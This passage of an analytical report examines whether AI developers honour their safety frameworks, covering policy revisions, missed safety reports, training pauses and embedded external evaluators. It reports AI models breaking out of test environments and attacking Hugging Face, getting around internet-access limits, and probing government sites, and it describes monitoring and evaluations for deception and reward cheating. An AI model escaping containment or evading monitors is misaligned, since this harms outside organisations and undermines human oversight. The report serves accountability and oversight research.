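A pause might also have failed to alarm anyone. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects developers to spend a long time unable to show either, and a company that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm.

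These arguments justify changing the policy, but they do not fully excuse how Anthropic had presented it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, writes that its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but notes that it always reserved the right to revise its commitments. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke its promises, but that admitting this in advance was better than breaking them quietly later.

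Karnofsky's point about incentives also implies, awkwardly, that if commercial pressure could distort Anthropic's judgment about whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could equally distort the company's judgment about whether to keep that threshold.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but speak for themselves, have mixed views. They first reacted badly to the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause because it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the old exception had already made the promise conditional. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

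On balance, Williams and Freund prefer honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. They suggest promises Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level. These suggestions slightly weaken the collective-action argument, since neither would have put Anthropic far behind its rivals.

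### Telling honest revision from self-serving revision

Outsiders can check when a company changed its safety framework, whether the change tightened or loosened the rules, what reasons were given and who approved it, but they can't see the company's motives.

People judge more fairly before they know which answer suits them, so a developer should settle what a threshold means before it has test results for a model that might cross it. If it can't, it could apply both the old and the new wording to that model and publish both results.

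Honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, the chance of six loosening changes in a row would be 1 in 64. This is only a rough guide, because early rules may have been too strict and one large change can outweigh several small ones. Anthropic's smaller changes in 2026 went both ways. Version 3.2 let the company's trust demand outside reviews. Under version 3.3, a model must provide more help to meet the threshold for new biological weapons, but the potential harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than "far beyond" it. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose its redactions, but reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full Risk Report.

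A stated reason is more convincing if outsiders can check it and if the company also follows it when doing so is against its interests. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason in version 3.0 for no longer mentioning nuclear weapons and hacking. Approval of a change is most convincing when it comes from people who would not gain from it.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Stated reason | Who approved it |
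|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders (May 2025) | Eight days before the standard first applied | Looser | Few employees could steal a model | Board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule (February 2026) | With the release of the model concerned | Looser | The wording was ambiguous | OpenAI; it named no outside approver |
| Anthropic drops the pause (February 2026) | Before it expected to need one | Looser, with new reporting duties | Rivals would not stop; costly thresholds distort judgment | Board, after consulting the trust |
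| Anthropic narrows its research threshold (July 2026) | While AI was taking over more research | Looser than in April, close to February | Steady progress may not accelerate | Board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI rewrites its framework (announced August 2026) | After a model appeared to reach Critical | Stricter safeguards; final wording to come | The old version no longer fits | Chief executive, under the existing rules |

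OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule does worst on these tests because the company resolved an ambiguity in its own favour when the answer affected a release. Anthropic's removal of the pause was a much bigger change, but it does better because the company announced it early and argued for it in public. Approval is the weak point in every row, since even Anthropic's trustees cannot veto a change to its policy.

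## Whether developers have kept their rules when doing so was costly

A developer can leave its framework unchanged and still ignore it when a launch is due. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases in which following the rules would have meant losing time, money or customers. Such cases are few, and most date from 2025 and 2026. Researchers have more systematic evidence on an older and broader set of promises.

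### Scores on the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and publishing reports on what the models could do.

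*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it met the indicator.

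The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, equivalent to 4. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The weakest area was model weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

Protecting weights against theft is one of the more expensive commitments, so the result could mean that companies mainly keep the promises that cost little. But a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. Some companies that scored zero hardly develop their own models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have done more than they disclosed, and that nobody can tell from public information whether the commitments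 changed what companies did. Many of the indicators, such as advancing safety research or supporting education about AI, describe things a large AI company might do anyway.

### Late and missing safety reports

When xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, it published no model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. It had also missed its May deadline for finishing its safety framework. An adviser to the company said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not check the results until xAI published a model card in late August.

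Publishing a summary would have taken xAI little effort if it had already run the tests. Otherwise, it would have had to delay the launch to keep its promise. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized the lapse, but it did xAI no obvious commercial harm. Within a week of the launch, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for three competitors.

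Other developers have published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised a report for every significant new public release, but it described this version as experimental. OpenAI launched its deep research tool on February 2, 2025, and published the safety report on February 25. That April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments for the Astra models. If that is correct, it would be a more serious lapse, because Astra was among the most capable models in the world.

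"Experimental" and "not a frontier model" may be fair descriptions, but in each case the company chose the description that excused it from publishing on time. Missing documents are the easiest lapses to notice, since anyone can see that a model is on sale and its report is not online, so their prominence in the record doesn't mean they are the most common or most dangerous kind.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

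A more serious case became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a partial reprint of the report, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

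OpenAI had already admitted part of this. According to Constantin, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. His account is compatible with the employees', but an honest misjudgment is harder to excuse if staff had pointed out the gap and managers had cited the release date in reply.

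The executives may not have broken a written rule. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs strong safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", and a test run may not count as deployment. The required safeguards also depend on the rating, so a company that underestimates a model can use weaker safeguards than it needs while believing that it has complied.

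According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but needed to improve faster. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made most of the daily security decisions. In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced staff complaints about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

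OpenAI's employees took their doubts to the people in charge, who wanted the models released on schedule. The report appeared on the day that OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House commitment. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards and the Mythos delay

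On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying its stronger ASL-3 protections for the first time. The policy then in force required this step because Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

Complying placed a real but limited burden on Anthropic. It had to tighten security against theft and run filters on the model's answers, which take computing power and can block legitimate questions about biology. It did not have to delay the launch, and it had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. The case shows that a framework can make a developer spend money on safeguards, but not what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

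The company gave up more with Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave a preview version to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. By November it was offering the same underlying model in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any user can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

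Anthropic's policy has no threshold for helping users to hack, so it did not require this delay. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, lists the delay among decisions that he says were good for safety and "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions were costly but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. Amodei was replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei regards these as ordinary business. A company can make expensive sacrifices over particular models while spending far more on building the next ones.

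### OpenAI's pauses

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

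In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. This was less than a full halt, but it could be consistent with OpenAI's framework in two ways. OpenAI may have thought that the duty to halt did not apply until it had confirmed the Critical rating, which it did on September 1. Or it may have judged that its new controls, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, met the Critical standard. If neither is true, it did less than its framework required. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the text because OpenAI itself decides what meets the standard.

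On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour. Many other projects also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI gave both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons.

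OpenAI also set itself a new rule that its monitoring systems should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Fortune, 2026). A fixed deadline leaves managers much less room to interpret the rule in their own favour than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize".

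On September 20, the new monitoring detected a model in training getting around the limits on its internet access. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1, and replaced the affected run with a new one. It considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, yet reacted more strongly to it than it had to the employees' warnings. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public products kept running throughout.

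The alert rule can explain why OpenAI paused the affected run, but the company stopped much more than that. It announced the pause on September 25, five days after the pause began and hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

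Three days later, after The Wall Street Journal broke the news, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual conference for software developers opened the next day. OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay left it without a new flagship for about seven weeks at most.

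That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would make the postponement easier to afford.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August with one of its own. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might warrant one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during security tests that summer. 北京商报 reports that in response the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

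### Anthropic's threshold finding before its share sale

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its stock market debut. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays the story. Anthropic's filings support the substance of the report but show that the company had made the underlying decision earlier.

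Anthropic meets its threshold for automated AI research if it observes or expects AI to help double the pace of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the document that Anthropic prepared for investors. In an early version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 version, nine days before trading began, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

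The plans activated at this threshold mostly concern monitoring and testing. Anthropic intends to record important AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It does not have to stop anything unless other conditions hold, such as a clear lead over its rivals. As of the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding.

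The finding is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic will declare a threshold met when doing so would hurt the company. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose important risks, whatever their safety policies require. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses the company of privately presenting this speedup as its competitive advantage.

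Anthropic may also have been late. In August it had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July. But most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The measurement was so close to the threshold that a developer could honestly have chosen either answer.

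Anthropic took a potentially more expensive step on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei announced a pause on the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards legislation he would like to see. The word "voluntary" suggests that Anthropic's policy did not require the pause.

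The cost will depend on how long the pause lasts. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier and can keep selling it. Pausing general release also does not by itself stop the company from training new models or using them internally. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics think going public will test Anthropic's commitment to safety. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a specific test: whether the people who can stop a release keep that power after the company misses a revenue target. Anthropic has not been public long enough for anyone to know.

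### Which decisions the frameworks required

| Decision | Did the written framework require it? | Known cost | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 (May 2025) | Yes | Filters and tighter security, but no delay | Company announcement |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos (April 2026) | No | Lost sales until safeguards were ready | Company announcement |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August 7) | Yes, though it may have required a full halt | Slower development | Company statement, given first to Axios |
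| OpenAI pauses some training (announced August 18) | Mostly not | Two weeks of training, and its largest run on hold | Company statement |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its top models (September 20 to October 1) | No | Eleven days and one abandoned run | Company statement, five days into the pause |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unclear | At most about seven weeks | Newspaper report, then company statement |
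| Anthropic meets its research threshold (November) | Yes, given its forecast | Monitoring and research, but no required delay | Filing for investors |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (November 30) | Apparently not | Depends on the length | Essay by its chief executive |

Most of the decisions that delayed a model or stopped its training went beyond what the frameworks clearly required. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for this.

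It also means that the cases are weak evidence on whether the frameworks bind anyone, since a developer that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. OpenAI's August and September pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, while legislators and the press were demanding a slowdown. Outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's caution came from its own judgment, which will matter if public attention moves elsewhere.

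The clearest test would be a case where a framework plainly required a long delay, a close rival was about to release a similar model, and nothing had yet gone wrong in public. No known case meets all three conditions. Astra comes closest. In that case, OpenAI restricted its work and began to rewrite the framework within two weeks.

### Whether anyone has been punished

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced disciplining anyone for breaking its safety framework. Anthropic publishes a policy protecting employees who report noncompliance, but neither its framework nor OpenAI's sets out penalties for people who violate it. Brokerage firms, by comparison, often dismiss advisers for misconduct.

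OpenAI's best-known personnel disputes were about other things. In November 2023, a month before OpenAI published its first framework, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

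In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said one reason was a memo he had sent the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Whoever is right, employees who remember the case may think it safer not to raise concerns.

There are good reasons to be lenient with individuals. Many people contribute to a decision about a model, and staff who fear punishment may hide their mistakes, as British doctors warned after the Bawa-Garba case. The argument for leniency is strong for an engineer who sets up a test badly and reports it, but much weaker for a manager who is clearly warned and still puts the launch date first. Developers may also have disciplined people privately, but a punishment that nobody hears about does little to deter others.

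### What a record built on disclosure leaves out

Which cases outsiders know about depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. Companies usually announce their own restraint because it makes them look responsible. They have much less reason to announce that they ignored a rule, so those cases tend to emerge through leaks, victims or missing documents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces 20 decisions in which following its rules would be costly, and follows them in 10. If it announces 8 of those 10, and outsiders discover only 2 of the 10 breaches, the public record will contain 8 cases of compliance and 2 breaches. The developer will appear to keep its rules 80% of the time when the true figure is 50%.

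The bias can also make a company look less careful than it is, because the company may quietly drop a dangerous project or delay a model that nobody outside had heard of. But a company can publicise that restraint whenever it likes, whereas it has to be forced or persuaded to publicise a breach.

Even the victims of an incident may not notice it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. According to 北京商报, two affected companies did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for telling them, but the incidents might have stayed secret if it had done neither.

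A breach can also take years to become public. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, disclosed the test to the public through The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account and then confirmed it.

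Developers sometimes report their own breaches, but usually minor ones. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had not always used the best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These admissions suggest that somebody was checking compliance, but they cannot show whether the company would be as open about a breach that put a major release in doubt.

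Breaches are hardest to detect when they cause no incident. If a team stops testing a model as soon as the results look reassuring, the developer releases the model on schedule and reports that it never crossed the threshold. An outsider cannot tell from that report whether the tests were thorough.

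## Outside evaluators chosen by the developers they assess

A developer would no longer control the evidence if an outside evaluator could read its internal test results and publish an opinion on them. But until recently, evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks a final test comes too late to prevent harm during internal use and cannot show whether the company's own procedures work, for instance whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees.

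The developer still sets the terms on which such an evaluator works, and the arrangement can fail in several ways:

- Selection. The developer can choose an evaluator that it expects to be friendly.
- Payment. An evaluator who depends on the developer's money may lose it by being strict.
- Access. The evaluator can judge only the models, records and staff that the developer makes available.
- Staffing. A handful of people cannot follow the work of thousands.
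- Redaction. The developer can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so that readers have to take it on trust.
- Publication. A developer with a veto can bury a bad finding, and one without a veto can decline to invite the evaluator back.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The joint commitment that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House on September 29, 2026, has the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

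1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
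4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

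A company could honour the accord with a thorough outside investigation or with a narrow one by a sympathetic firm. The accord apparently leaves open who hires the external auditor. After Enron, Congress made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a public company's auditor, so that executives would not choose the people who checked their accounts.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic had promised more than the accord called for. On September 12, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and on October 15 it announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

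Donations fund most of METR's work. METR does not accept money from Anthropic or other AI companies, or donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data in its first big assessment at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

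Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can require METR to redact sensitive information in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic also writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits that principle less well than METR does, because it has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude.

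METR's first major assessment under these terms came out on November 5. Its evaluators, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews with company staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

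METR could publish this conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

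Redaction had been a much smaller problem in a pilot early in the year, in which METR studied the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with noted exceptions, no redacted information mattered to its conclusions. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is probably more valuable to rivals than evidence about whether its agents misbehave. If so, redaction will be heaviest on one of the questions that matter most to Anthropic's framework.

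Secrecy weakens an important defence against friendly evaluators. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it would then be "much harder for AI companies to get away with" hiring lenient evaluators. She also warns that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young, and companies' safety claims too vague, for anyone simply to verify those claims. When the evidence can be interpreted in several ways and most of it is secret, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

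### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Gyges wrote in September, after Amodei's pledge but before Anthropic published its terms.

Gyges first points to social ties that METR has disclosed. Some of METR's staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

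METR's funding is also less separate from Anthropic than it looks. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation METR split off from, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits this is unproven. METR also lists support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR bans donations from employees of AI companies, but the ban does not cover investors.

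Gyges then points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. For comparison, INPO's review of one nuclear site takes 100 to 120 person-weeks if the whole team works throughout. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and covered one question. Six people working all year could do far more than that, so Gyges's claim that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing is too sweeping. But they would still have to choose a few questions and leave the rest to the company.

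The biggest weakness may be that Anthropic can revoke the evaluators' access, though Gyges puts the least weight on this. METR's staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. This could address the weakness if a government agreed to take on that role.

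METR's published disagreements are the best evidence against Gyges. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

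The next disagreement mattered more because it concerned whether Anthropic had met its threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that it had. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its August report than in the public one. In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more than "less than two".

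Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that statement, but the company had already been expecting to meet the threshold.

METR evidently does not approve everything Anthropic writes. But in both reviews it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither review gave Anthropic a reason to hold back a model. A harder test would be a finding that stopped a profitable release, and METR has not yet had to publish one from inside the company. Until it does, its record is better evidence that it is independent of Anthropic than that it has any power over the company.

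### OpenAI's four assessors

On the day of Amodei's pledge, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
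| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

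The assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, but only as far as each assessment requires. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator, so the pilot may well satisfy it.

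Mowshowitz also thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily. His main doubt about the partners concerns Goodfire, whose work looks to him like a contractor's. According to a news report he cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but an evaluator still has a conflict of interest if the company it assesses might buy it.

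### Apollo's principles

Apollo Research has two main principles for work of this kind. Evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, early enough to see a model in training. They also need what Apollo calls "meta-transparency", the right to tell the public under what conditions they worked and what they could not find out. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that right as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

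Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Readers can use these explanations to judge how far to trust a reassuring report, but the right to give them doesn't make an evaluator independent, because a lenient evaluator could have the same right and make little use of it.

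Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal. Suppose the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had told an embedded evaluator instead of a newspaper. Without seeing the emails, the evaluator could not have published the warning unless OpenAI agreed to confirm it. The evaluator could still have said that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions.

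Apollo got less access than its own principles require. On September 29 it argued that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access, and seven weeks later it accepted "scoped rules of access" at OpenAI. It may have judged that a limited pilot was better than none and could lead to more. But the compromise also shows that an evaluator has a weak bargaining position when the developer can choose another one.

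### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires heavily polluting plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants traditionally chose and paid these auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help.

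The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

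Reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in factory smoke, while 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. When the same auditor worked under both systems, its reports were more accurate at the plants that had not hired it, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular firms.

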